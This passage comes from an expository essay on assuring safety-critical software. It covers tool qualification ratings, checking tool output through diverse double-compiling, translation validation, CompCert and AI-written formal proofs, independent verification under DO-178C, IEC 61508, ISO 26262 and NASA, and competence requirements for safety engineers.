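Doing this for a real project means tracking a great many possible failures. Wildmoser and colleagues describe two ways to list them. An analyst can go through the tool's functions and ask what might go wrong in each, or go through its output files and apply guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong" to each part. They found that working from functions took significantly more effort and often produced several versions of the same failure. However, working from functions is useful when a tool turns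 out to need qualification, because the analyst then knows which functions to test.

The team then assigns countermeasures to each failure. Slotosch and colleagues distinguish checks, which detect an error after it has happened, from restrictions, which prevent it by limiting the inputs or functions people use. A check counts only if the relevant data reaches it. Their software looks for checks that fail this condition and calculates the ratings.

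The method was applied to an automotive tool chain with 37 tools and 136 separate uses. With only the checks that the developers already performed, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3. The developers then added checks, most of which took little extra work, such as reading a log to confirm that the compiler had run with the right options. Ten of the 11 tools dropped to TCL1, and the other stayed at TCL2.

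The analysis took two days per tool on average. Slotosch and colleagues compare this with a quick classification from the literature, which covered 25 of the tools and left 12 to qualify. At an assumed ten days each, qualifying those 12 would take 120 days, while analysing the 25 tools and qualifying one would take 60. The comparison leaves out the recurring work of performing the added checks. If the checks took three days per release, the 60-day saving would be gone after 20 releases. Most of the paper's authors worked for Validas, which developed the analysis software. The paper reports lower ratings but not how many tool errors the added checks caught.

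### Objections and replies

Critics say the TD rating is subjective, and Siemens agrees. The definition sets no threshold for "high confidence". One engineer might use TD1 for a check that misses 1 percent of errors and another for a check that misses 20 percent. With the generator that introduces a fault in one release out of 100, the first check would let a fault through in one release out of 10,000 and the second in one out of 500. Wildmoser and colleagues warn that an unsystematic analysis will largely reflect the analyst's experience and bias.

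Defenders reply that the analysis at least puts each failure and its check in writing, where others can challenge them. In the 37-tool project, for example, the developers who used the tools reviewed a draft and rejected some of the proposed checks. Wildmoser and colleagues also suggest comparing a tool's listed possible failures with its actual ones to see how many the analyst foresaw. These safeguards help prevent careless ratings, but they don't measure how often a check misses an error.

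A related worry is that projects will classify every tool as TCL1 to avoid qualifying it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support For ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, a sponsored article about chip design tools, criticises vendors who claim TCL1 for a tool chain made up entirely of their own products, and notes that a design may compile cleanly on one vendor's tools but show problems on another's. The same publication's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* replies that TCL1 was never the goal, since a project may use TCL2 and TCL3 tools if it qualifies them.

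That is correct, but it doesn't remove the incentive. A better safeguard is to count only the checks people actually perform, as Slotosch and colleagues did before adding new ones, and to ask for records of those checks. The rating also has to be reviewed whenever the workflow changes. ZVEI warns that removing a redundant tool may invalidate the argument for another tool's rating, and a team trying to save money may not remember why it had both tools.

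Vendors also sell pre-qualified tools, with a certificate and a kit of documents and tests. These save customers a lot of work but may not cover what the customer does. TÜV SÜD, which issues such certificates, says they are valid only for the certified versions, and that users must follow the manual and must themselves rate any use it doesn't list. Danfoss' *PLUS+1 Development tools IEC 61508 2010 certificate of version 10.0.x* covers several programming languages in a tool for vehicle controllers but excludes C code developed outside it. Siemens has seen qualification reports that claim to cover all future versions, and rightly calls that claim false. It adds that if a certificate assumes a particular sequence of tools, even a slight difference in the customer's sequence voids the certificate.

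As ZVEI says, the customer was always responsible for using the tool suitably. With a certified tool, the customer only has to compare the certificate with the project. This is quick for a common use of a current version, and the vendor has probably tested the tool more thoroughly than any one customer could. A team that files the certificate without making the comparison has no evidence about its own use of the tool.

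### The same generator in a car and an aircraft

Slotosch and colleagues write that aviation classifies tools without regard to whether the development process would catch their errors. This is true of the table that sets the TQL, but a project reaches that table only if it skips a check of the tool's output that DO-178C prescribes. The two schemes therefore agree about a code generator in some projects and disagree in others:

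| How the project uses the generator | Car, ASIL D | Aircraft, Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the generated code systematically | TCL3, qualification needed | TQL-1 |
| A back-to-back test replaces review of the generated code | TCL1 if the assessor accepts TD1, no qualification | TQL-1 |
| The team reviews and tests the generated code in full | TCL1, no qualification | No qualification |

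In the middle case, the aircraft project may have to pay for thousands of hours of qualification work that the car project avoids. Some of that work finds errors that the car project's back-to-back test would miss. For example, a rounding rule that fails only at very low speeds could pass a test that runs every branch, but a reviewer might catch it. But the back-to-back test runs the machine code that goes into the car, so it also checks the compiler's work, which the generator's qualification doesn't cover. For a generator that one team uses on one product, the test is probably the better use of the money.

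## The view that a tool's output should be checked

Some engineers would rather check each of a tool's outputs than show that the tool is reliable. A check can be far simpler than the work it checks. Finding the prime factors of a 200-digit number can take months of computing, but multiplying them together to confirm the answer takes a fraction of a second, however they were found. A project that can check its compiler's output this reliably can use an unqualified compiler, or even one whose maker it distrusts.

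### Thompson's attack and Wheeler's reply

Reading a program's source code isn't enough to check the program, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret second password. The login program's source is unchanged, but anyone reading the compiler's source would notice the change there. So the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source. The source of both programs is then clean, but every new copy of the compiler carries the attack, because people build each new compiler with the old one.

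David Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), describes a test for this. A team that suspects compiler A and has its source code compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, T, to produce a program, A1. A1's machine code differs from A's because T generates code differently, but A1 should translate programs as A's source specifies. The team then uses A1 to compile A's source again, which produces A2. If A contains only what its source specifies, A and A2 should be identical bit for bit, since both came from the same source by the same translation rules. If A carries Thompson's attack, it contains instructions that A2 lacks.

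Wheeler proved that, under stated assumptions, a match means the compiler corresponds to its source. He tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler corrupted on purpose. Compiler T can be buggy or malicious, as long as it translates A's source correctly and that source doesn't trigger hidden code in T. Compilation also has to be repeatable, so a date stamp in the output would spoil the comparison. A match does not show whether the source itself is good, so somebody still has to read it.

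### Comparing the output with the source

Engineers at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station checked the compiler's output directly. The station's protection software, written in PL/M-86, shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Analysts had examined the source code in detail, but their work would have had little value if the compiler had mistranslated the code. Pavey and Winsborrow describe the check in *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (1993). The engineers took the machine code from the memory chips that would go into the reactor's computers, and translated both it and the source code into the language of an analysis tool, MALPAS. They then used the tool to prove, one procedure at a time, that the two versions did the same thing. Because they started from the chips, the comparison also covered the linker, which joins the compiled pieces, and the step that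 wrote the program into memory.

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman named the general idea in *Translation Validation* (1998). After every run of a compiler or code generator, a separate program called a validator tries to prove that that run's output has the same meaning as its input. Suppose a program divides a whole number *x* by two. A compiler may replace the division with a right shift, which is faster and moves the number's binary digits one place to the right. For 6, both operations give 3. For −3, division in C gives −1 but the shift gives −2, so a correct compiler adds an adjustment for negative numbers. If a compiler left out the adjustment, the compiled program would still pass a test suite with only positive inputs. A validator would treat *x* as unknown, check whether the two results can ever differ, and report a value such as −3.

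The validator has to be run on every build, and it sometimes rejects a correct translation because it can't analyse an optimisation. Someone then has to investigate or turn the optimisation off. This extra work is reasonable for reactor software that changes rarely, but it's more of a burden for a product with daily builds, unless the whole comparison runs automatically.

### Proofs and small checkers

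Translation validation works when there is an exact original to compare with. For other claims, such as that a braking program never divides by zero, a tool can produce a mathematical proof and a second tool can check it. Finding a proof takes search and guesswork, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) do this checking in a small core program, the kernel, so the rest of the system doesn't have to be trusted.

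*Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much error this arrangement can tolerate. Its AI agent, AutoRocq, proves facts about programs by proposing steps to Rocq. On one problem, 48 of its 59 attempts failed, and it still finished a valid proof in under three minutes. The failed attempts used computing time, but they could not produce a false proof unless the kernel was faulty. Overall, AutoRocq proved 30.9 percent of the program-related statements in the test set.

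In a regulated project, the kernel may be the only part worth qualifying. RTCA's supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets aviation projects use proofs in place of some reviews and tests, but DO-330 still applies to the tools. In a NASA-funded project, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (2017), Wagner, Cofer and colleagues looked at having an analysis tool write a proof certificate for each result, and prepared a qualification package for the program that checks the certificates. Developers can then change the analysis tool as often as they like.

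### CompCert, a compiler proved correct

A team can also prove a tool correct once, so that nobody has to check each output. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this for CompCert, a C compiler. They proved that if CompCert accepts a program whose behaviour the C language defines, the assembly code it generates behaves as that program prescribes. Tu and colleagues put the effort at six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof, eight times the length of the compiler. CompCert also uses validation internally. Originally, an unproved program assigned variables to processor registers, and a proved validator checked each result.

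The theorem doesn't cover programs that break the rules of C, for instance by reading past the end of an array. It also doesn't cover the preprocessor, which expands abbreviations in the source before compilation, or the assembler and linker, which turn the assembly code into an executable file. It depends on handwritten formal descriptions of C and of the processor.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used a program called Csmith to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested sometimes generated wrong code without warning.

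CompCert was among them, but its wrong-code bugs came from parts that the proof didn't cover. Some were in the front end, which was unproved at the time. In another case, CompCert put the number −44,432 in a 16-bit instruction field, where the lowest possible value is −32,768. The formal description of the processor had omitted that limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted. After the fixes, the researchers spent about six years of processor time testing the development version of CompCert and found no wrong code. This is unusually good evidence for a proof, because they were trying to find mistakes and had found them in every other compiler they tested.

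Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) describe how the engine maker MTU used the CompCert compiler for the software that controls emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants, under the nuclear software standard IEC 60880 and IEC 61508. CompCert's correctness proof covered only the translation from C to assembly. For the remaining steps, the qualification relied on tests and on Valex, a validator that compares the finished executable with the assembly code.

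### AI tools that write code

A language model would be very hard to qualify because it has none of the written translation rules that TQL-1 requires. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can write complete requirements for turning any English request into a correct program. The same request can produce different code on different days, so a successful test is only weak evidence about the next run. Vendors also replace their models every few months, while qualifying an ordinary code generator can take years of an engineer's time, so a vendor might withdraw a model before a project had finished qualifying it.

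Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI-written code has "no path to certification" under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262 if people accept it with little review. They propose verifying the output instead. Their system, FORGE, has an AI model write Java code from a list of requirements, extracts formal models from the code, and passes these to three verification tools. One checks individual functions, another explores how the whole controller can behave over time, and the third proves properties such as the absence of deadlock, where the program gets stuck. FORGE returns each failure to the AI model as an instruction for its next attempt.

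Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on three robot controllers, five times each, and all 15 runs produced code that passed every check. None of 30 single attempts without feedback did. When the model got feedback from the compiler but not the verifiers, every run still failed verification. However, the controllers were small, at roughly 220 to 620 lines, and the tools check a model extracted from the Java, not the Java itself. If the extraction drops a line, the proofs apply to a different program. Wei and colleagues count it as an advantage that developers never have to read the formal models, but developers who don't read them are unlikely to notice such a mistake.

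Existing rules support checking the output. DO-178C exempts a generator from qualification if the team fully verifies its output, whether or not the generator is an AI model. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 likewise sets lighter requirements for a tool if other checks would reveal its errors. Much of the recent regulatory work on AI concerns models that run inside the product. EASA's November 2025 proposal on trustworthy AI, for example, covers aviation systems that use machine learning.

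### The proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently the main objection to proving software correct was the amount of work involved. Tu and colleagues report that the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 22 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to reduce that work, because a model can write the proof as well as the code. Kleppmann wrote of such models that "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof.

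In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described the largest demonstration so far, carried out with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs to look for crashes. Random testing can cover only a sample of the possible inputs, because even ten bytes have about 10²⁴ possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take some 38 million years. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into theorems about every input up to a set size.

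EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The AI model Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them, in a project that took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No person will ever read the proofs, and this approach doesn't require anyone to. During the project, Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

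The theorems are about compiled programs, so they don't depend on the compiler. The advantages, according to Keles (2026) in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, are that nobody has to trust the compiler, which is a large and buggy program, and that one description of the processor works for every programming language. But the proofs cover only programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Someone who compiles the same library for an ordinary laptop gets different machine code, which no theorem covers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a first proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on x86, the usual laptop and server architecture, whose instructions are harder to describe formally.

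The bigger limitation for a safety case is that "never crashes" is a weak property. A braking program that ignored the pedal and always commanded zero pressure would satisfy it.

### What still has to be trusted

Someone has to state what the program should do, and a checker will accept a proof of the wrong statement. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberate example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a Lean statement that looks like the conjecture but uses a subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 counts as 0. Under this statement, the primes 3 and 3 pass as a pair that sums to 20, and to every larger even number. Six separate checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. The pair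 gave the correct sum for only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested.

An AI model could make this kind of mistake by accident when it turns written requirements into formal ones. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do this for nine aerospace systems from Lockheed Martin. Their method reached 46.5 percent verification accuracy, about the same as an established NASA tool, and the models they compared sometimes misread a requirement. Current models are much stronger, so that figure is out of date. But a better model doesn't remove the difficulty, because a request in English gives a validator no exact original to compare the result with. At Sizewell B, the source code was that original. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce,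 the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. Their employer sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but Karazoupis's example supports it.

The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another open problem, and Lean accepted it. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove anything. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because that version had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a minimal example. Kleppmann had described the proof checker as a small program that is itself verified, which was too generous a description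 of Lean's kernel at the time.

Lean's developers responded much as Wheeler had to Thompson. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes an option that rechecks a proof with several kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a consistency proof that Claude wrote under close human supervision and the official kernel checked. The compiler that built con-leche might still have a bug, so the developers also made a version in Rust and proved that it follows the same algorithm. Two programs built with different compilers would then both have to accept a false proof. This protects much better than a single kernel, though both versions still rely on the same mathematical description of Lean's logic.

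Even if the checker is correct, a theorem about a program is about a mathematical model of the computer that runs it. According to OpenNET, the proofs for the 123 libraries don't cover programs that do several things at once, libraries that load while a program is running, or hardware that malfunctions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports 105 million test runs of an AI-written compression program with proofs in Lean. The runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two bugs outside the proofs' scope, including one in the supporting software that every Lean program uses.

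Keles would therefore drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have developers state which properties they proved, of what, and under what assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation publishes such a list for one of its proofs, including the official RISC-V description, the programs that translated it into Lean, and the wording of the theorems. For a braking controller, the list would include the processor, the sensors and the requirement for how hard the brakes should engage. A proof can't check those, so the team would still have to test the finished unit on a circuit board and in a car.

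## The view that the checker must be separate from the maker

Before anyone can test a program or prove it correct, someone has to decide what its requirements mean, and a person who misinterprets them is unlikely to notice. Most safety standards therefore call for someone other than the maker to check the work when a failure could kill people.

Suppose a chemical plant's shutdown program must close a valve once the pressure "has been above 10 bar for two seconds". The engineer who wrote this requirement meant two seconds in total within any minute, because the pressure there tends to surge and dip. The programmer takes it to mean two seconds without a break. If the programmer also writes the tests, they will hold the pressure at 11 bar for three seconds, the valve will close and the tests will pass. A second engineer, reading the requirement for the first time, might include a brief dip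 in pressure, and that test will fail. Even a tester who misreads the requirement in some third way is useful, because the test will fail and people will then recheck the wording.

If one reader in ten misreads a requirement in a particular way, a separate tester who reads it independently cuts the chance that the mistake gets through from one in ten to one in a hundred. Whether people read independently is disputed, but a separate tester still helps unless they share every one of the programmer's misreadings.

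The other argument is that a checker who shares the maker's deadline and boss is under pressure to explain away failures. An engineer whose release is three weeks late has an incentive to blame a failed test on the test equipment, and colleagues under the same pressure will be inclined to agree. A checker with a different boss has less to gain from that explanation. An outside team can also improve the work without finding any faults. The US Air Force has found that developers take more care when they know a capable outside team will look at their work, according to *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a study of the Space Shuttle's software published by National Academies Press.

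### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The usual definitions of independence come from IEEE 1012, a verification and validation standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It divides independence into three kinds (IEEE, 2005).

Technical independence means that the checkers did not help develop the software and work out for themselves what problem it is meant to solve. They also use their own test and analysis tools where they can. If they have to share a compiler or simulator with the developers, they first test it for errors that might hide faults in the software. IEEE exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use from this testing, which is generous, given that random testing found bugs in GCC, a compiler with such a history.

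Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to an organisation separate from the developers and the programme's managers. The checkers choose which parts to examine, how and when. They send their findings to the developers and the managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise a project that runs short of money can pay for repairs by cancelling the analysis that would have found more faults.

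A team can have one kind of independence without another. In the early 1990s the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the director of the centre, so the Shuttle programme could not give it orders, but the programme paid for part of its checking. National Academies Press therefore classes the office as managerially but not financially independent. A teammate who had no part in writing a program, and who tests it from the requirements, has a good deal of technical independence but no managerial or financial independence.

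IEEE describes five common arrangements. The "classical" one has all three kinds of independence, and IEEE says regulations generally require it where an error could kill people. The US Navy used it for the Trident submarine, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. In the "modified" form, a lead contractor manages the whole development and hires a separate company to check the software. IEEE counts this as financially independent because the checkers have their own budget. National Academies Press is more critical because the checkers get both their instructions and their funding from the part of the lead contractor that also directs the developers. That reading seems better, since a separate budget gives little protection if the person who sets it is responsible for delivering on time.

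The other three forms keep the checkers closer to the developers and matter mostly for the later argument about distance. The classification has lasted, and the Malaysian government agency Jabatan Digital Negara takes the same three kinds of independence from the 2012 edition. It adds that checkers should be independent "both in reality and perceptions". IEEE (2025) published the current edition.

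### What the standards require

In aviation, DO-178C marks some of its objectives "with independence", which means that someone other than an item's author must verify it. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from the tool vendor LDRA, summarises the official guidance. The checker need not work for a different company or report to a different manager, because the aim is only to stop one misinterpretation from reaching both the design and the check. Whoever writes the source code must not write the tests based on its detailed, low-level requirements, but can write tests from the high-level requirements, on the grounds that people usually develop those together. A tool can also replace the second person if its check is equivalent to a human one, which gives teams another reason to qualify tools.

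The number of objectives that need independence rises with the software level. At Levels C and D, these objectives concern quality assurance, which audits whether the team followed its own process. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the FAA, lists 13 verification objectives that need independence from Level B upwards. They include checks that each tier of requirements complies with the tier above, that the algorithms are accurate, that the source code implements the detailed requirements, and that the tests cover enough of the code. Rapita Systems' totals also rise by 13 from Level C to Level B, and by another 12 at Level A.

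It is hard to tell from DO-178C why these 13 checks were chosen. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the standard's reasoning and often found none in the text. The committee that wrote it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why, and least of all about which objectives belonged at which level. So a Level B project that lets authors do one of these checks on their own work breaks the rule, but nobody can tell from the standard how much safety it has lost.

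IEC 61508 focuses more on the assessor's position in the organisation. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's minimum requirements, which run from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4. At SIL 2 and SIL 3 the standard gives a minimum and a stricter option that may suit the project better, for example when the design is new or complicated. A second table sets the same levels of independence by the consequences of a failure, from minor injuries to very many deaths. Intertek (2026), which sells these assessments, advises companies to decide how independent the assessor must be at the planning stage, because a project that brings in an independent organisation late may have to redo work.

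Definitions of independence require less separation than the word suggests. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), guidance for American mines based on IEC 61508, defines an independent person as one separate from the activities and direct responsibilities of a specific phase of the work. Read literally, this lets an engineer who wrote the requirements assess the coding. That engineer would quickly notice code that departs from the requirements, but would probably overlook a mistake in the requirements themselves.

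ISO 26262 has four grades of independence for its confirmation measures, which are the reviews, audits and assessments that check whether a project has achieved functional safety. At I0 the measure is only recommended, but if the company carries it out, someone other than the author must do it. At I1 it is compulsory. At I2 the reviewer must come from a different team, with a different immediate boss. At I3 the reviewer must come from a department or organisation with independent management, resources and authority to release the product. The grade depends on what is being checked as well as the ASIL. The review of the hazard analysis is always I3, because that analysis sets the ASIL, and a team that underrated a hazard would otherwise lower the standard for its own checking.

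The European railway standards define roles such as designer, implementer, tester, verifier, validator and assessor, and restrict which of them one person may hold. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the people who design and write the software may not verify or validate it, and the project manager may not overrule the validator.

| Standard | Lower levels | Middle levels | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, verification of aircraft software | C and D: no verification objectives need independence | B: 13 objectives | A: 25 objectives |
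| IEC 61508, assessment of industrial systems | SIL 1: independent person | SIL 2: person, preferably department; SIL 3: department, preferably organisation | SIL 4: independent organisation |
| ISO 26262, functional safety assessment of cars | ASIL A: none; ASIL B: I0 | ASIL C: I2 | ASIL D: I3 |
| Railway software | SIL 1 and 2: one person may combine more roles | | SIL 3 and 4: developers may not verify or validate; validator free of the project manager |

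Even the strictest independence requirements for aircraft, industry and cars can allow a checker from the same company. Under IEC 61508, as Omron explains, a company's own unit can count as an independent organisation if it has the right skills and its management and resources are separate from the main development's. A small firm may have to look outside the company even for an independent person. IEC (2026) lists a new annex of requirements on levels of independence among the changes to part 1 in the next edition.

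### Three types of inspection body

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 classifies bodies that inspect things like boilers, lifts and pressure vessels as type A, B or C, according to their ties to what they inspect.

A type A body is a third party. Neither it nor its staff may design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the kind of item it inspects. A type B body is a separate, identifiable part of an organisation that does some of those things, and it inspects only for that organisation. A refinery's inspection department is a typical case. A type C body also belongs to an organisation that does some of those things, but it may sell inspections to others. A boiler maker could run one if it kept responsibility for inspection separate from responsibility for design and manufacture, and if nobody inspected an item they had designed or made.

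The letters don't rank the bodies by skill. The refinery's inspectors may know its pipes far better than a visiting type A inspector. Type A status doesn't remove financial dependence either, because the owner or manufacturer usually still pays for the inspection.

### NASA's programme

NASA has tried to build all three kinds of independence into a permanent organisation. *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), by the NASA Office of Inspector General, traces the idea to the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the presidential commission that investigated it. Two years later the National Research Council found that the company that developed the Shuttle's software had also verified and validated it. It recommended assigning independent checking to bodies outside both the Shuttle programme and the NASA centres that developed and operated the Shuttle.

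The programme has its main office in Fairmont, West Virginia, far from the big NASA centres. It answers to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance and has its own line in NASA's budget, so the managers of a project that is late or over budget can't cut their checkers' funding. Each year the Office of the Chief Engineer asks the centres what software they are developing and picks out the projects where a failure is most likely and would be worst. The head of safety then decides which of these to fund.

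This arrangement protects the checkers from the projects, but not from a shortage of money. In the 2014 budget year NASA identified 17 projects that needed independent checking and could pay for 13. The other four had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it. The inspector general complained that NASA's waiver process did not require projects to record that extra risk in the database where safety specialists would see it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) had found that NASA was not making sure every relevant project was considered, but by 2014 the inspector general was satisfied with how NASA identified and selected projects.

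The programme cost $37.5 million in 2013, and a third of that went on buildings and administration. NASA had paid $993,000 for a new roof and a roofing consultant on a building it didn't own. The inspector general estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million on the building over four years. In 2014, 13 projects shared about $25.5 million for services, or roughly $2 million each, so that saving would have paid for about one more project a year.

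Spending $2 million on a mission worth $1 billion is justified if it lowers the chance of losing the mission by 0.2 percentage points. But nobody could confirm such an effect from the record of losses, because it would take tens of thousands of missions to distinguish a loss rate of 1.8 percent from one of 2 percent.

Evaluators therefore count faults instead. IEEE suggests dividing the number of faults the independent team found by the number found by everyone. If the team found 30 of 100 known faults, it scores 30 percent. IEEE warns that a low score could mean poor checkers or good developers, and says there is no consensus on how to measure this work. The score also includes faults that the developers would have caught later themselves. If the developers would have caught 25 of the 30, the team kept only five out of the finished product, though finding the other 25 early may still have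 saved money.

The Air Force told the Shuttle study that its independent teams had found errors that everyone else would have overlooked. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, new tools and new perspectives revealed new issues on the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. Both organisations had chosen to pay for the checking they described, so they were likely to describe it favourably. Still, their reports are good evidence that outsiders find some serious faults that capable insiders miss. The reports don't give a rate of errors found or a return on investment, and they don't show whether NASA would have found more faults by spending the same money on the developers' own tests.

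### What distance costs

The most serious objection to independence is that the people who built a system know it best. An outsider has to learn how it works, often from documents that leave out what everyone on the project knows, and misses problems that come up only in casual conversation, such as a sensor that has been acting strangely.

The Air Force was enthusiastic about independent checking, but it told the Shuttle study that findings took longer to arrive when its checkers were further from the developers' daily work. A fault is much more expensive to fix if it is reported after the developers have built other components on top of it, and a manager close to a deadline will be tempted to leave it in.

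Outside assessors can learn little about a system in assessments under IEC 61508 and its process industry version, IEC 61511. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, says that an external company often carries out these assessments. One or two people typically prepare for a few days, then spend one or two days on site, where they spot-check the main documents and interview staff. They may discover that nobody calculated a valve's response time, but they have little chance of noticing that the calculation rests on a wrong assumption about the valve. The Nimrod safety case also had an outside adviser, but it failed to identify the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

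Defenders of independence reply that a checker can sit with the developers without working for them. In what IEEE calls the "integrated" form, the checkers read unfinished work and comment at the developers' own reviews, but a separate organisation manages and pays them. NASA does something similar on a small scale. Its programme had 22 contractors working at four NASA centres in 2014.

The embedded evaluators whom some AI companies now admit come from outside organisations, so they are closer to IEEE's "integrated" form. IEEE's own "embedded" form is nearly the opposite, because the checkers are the developer's staff, work under the developer's control, and mainly confirm that people followed the procedures. Its "internal" form also uses the developer's staff, though preferably not those who worked on the software.

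The reply answers the objection about access, and most of the objection about knowledge. But checkers who sit in the developers' meetings for a year will start to share the developers' assumptions, including any wrong ones, which is why IEEE rates the technical independence of the integrated form as only conditional. In the shutdown example, a checker who had heard the programmer explain the two-second rule would probably have written the same test the programmer did.

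A project can limit this loss by having the checkers write their tests from the requirements before they see the code or discuss it with its authors, and join the developers afterwards. Or it can use two groups of checkers, as the Shuttle programme did. IBM's internal checkers reported to a different part of the company from its developers and knew the software well, while the contractor Intermetrics, which reported to NASA, concentrated on the software for ascent and descent. Two groups cost more than one, so this makes most sense for the parts of a system where a missed fault would kill someone.

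## The view that evidence depends on competent people

A second group of checkers helps only if its members would recognise a wrong result. Many safety engineers therefore think regimes should require the people who produce and judge evidence to prove their competence, even if they have good tools and work in separate teams.

Suppose a chemical plant's shutdown system has two valves in the same pipe, and closing either one stops the flow. Each valve fails to close one time in 200. An engineer multiplies the two chances and reports that both will fail one time in 40,000, which meets the target of one in 10,000. The engineer uses qualified software, and a separate team repeats the calculation and gets the same answer. But both valves carry the same sticky liquid. If one failure in ten comes from residue that jams both valves, they will fail together about one time in 2,000, five times as often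 as the target allows. Repeating the calculation can't reveal this because the arithmetic is correct, but someone who had worked with such valves would probably have asked about the liquid.

Generowicz (2013), in *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment*, cites an analysis of 35 major industrial accidents between 1987 and 2012. At least 90 percent resulted from several systematic failures rather than random equipment breakdowns. Systematic failures are faults that people introduce through mistakes in specification, design, installation or operation. This is a good reason to care about human error but a weaker reason to send engineers on courses, because Generowicz thinks the underlying problems tend to be managerial, while functional safety courses are almost all for technical staff.

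### What the standards mean by competence

The usual British definition of competence comes from *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, wrote with two professional bodies. It defines competent people as those whose qualifications, experience and personal qualities suit their duties. They know how their equipment can fail, understand how their organisation works and communicate well. They also know the limits of their own knowledge and are willing to point them out. This is especially important for checkers, because those who don't realise they lack the necessary knowledge will approve work they can't properly judge.

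Competence in this sense is specific to a task. In HSE's example, a programmer competent to write software for a car's engine may not know how a computer-controlled suspension can fail, and is not fully competent to write suspension software until they learn this.

The first edition of IEC 61508 said that everyone involved in safety work "should" have suitable training, knowledge, experience and qualifications, but only the people who carried out functional safety assessments had to be competent, according to Process Engineering's *A fresh approach to functional safety*. The 2010 edition extended the requirement to everyone with a defined safety activity. Clause 6 of IEC (2010) also requires the organisation to appoint people with overall responsibility for the system. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* explains that the organisation's procedures must cover refresher training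 and continued assessment, but that not everybody has to be a safety expert. Someone who installs a pressure sensor, for example, has to be competent at that task.

IEC 61511, the version for the process industry, has similar rules. The process safety firm Primatech summarises them as requiring people, departments and organisations to be competent in the activities for which they are accountable. The first edition only recommended considering a list of knowledge areas, but the engineering company ABB (2015) notes that the second edition makes the list compulsory.

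Generowicz points out that neither standard specifies how to define or assess competence. The employer decides what a competent software tester can do, what evidence proves it and who judges that evidence. One company might watch its testers at work while another only reads their CVs. The third edition of IEC 61508 may reduce this freedom. The IEC now lists more detailed competence requirements among the edition's main changes, though the corresponding list in its February 2025 draft did not include them.

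### The British frameworks

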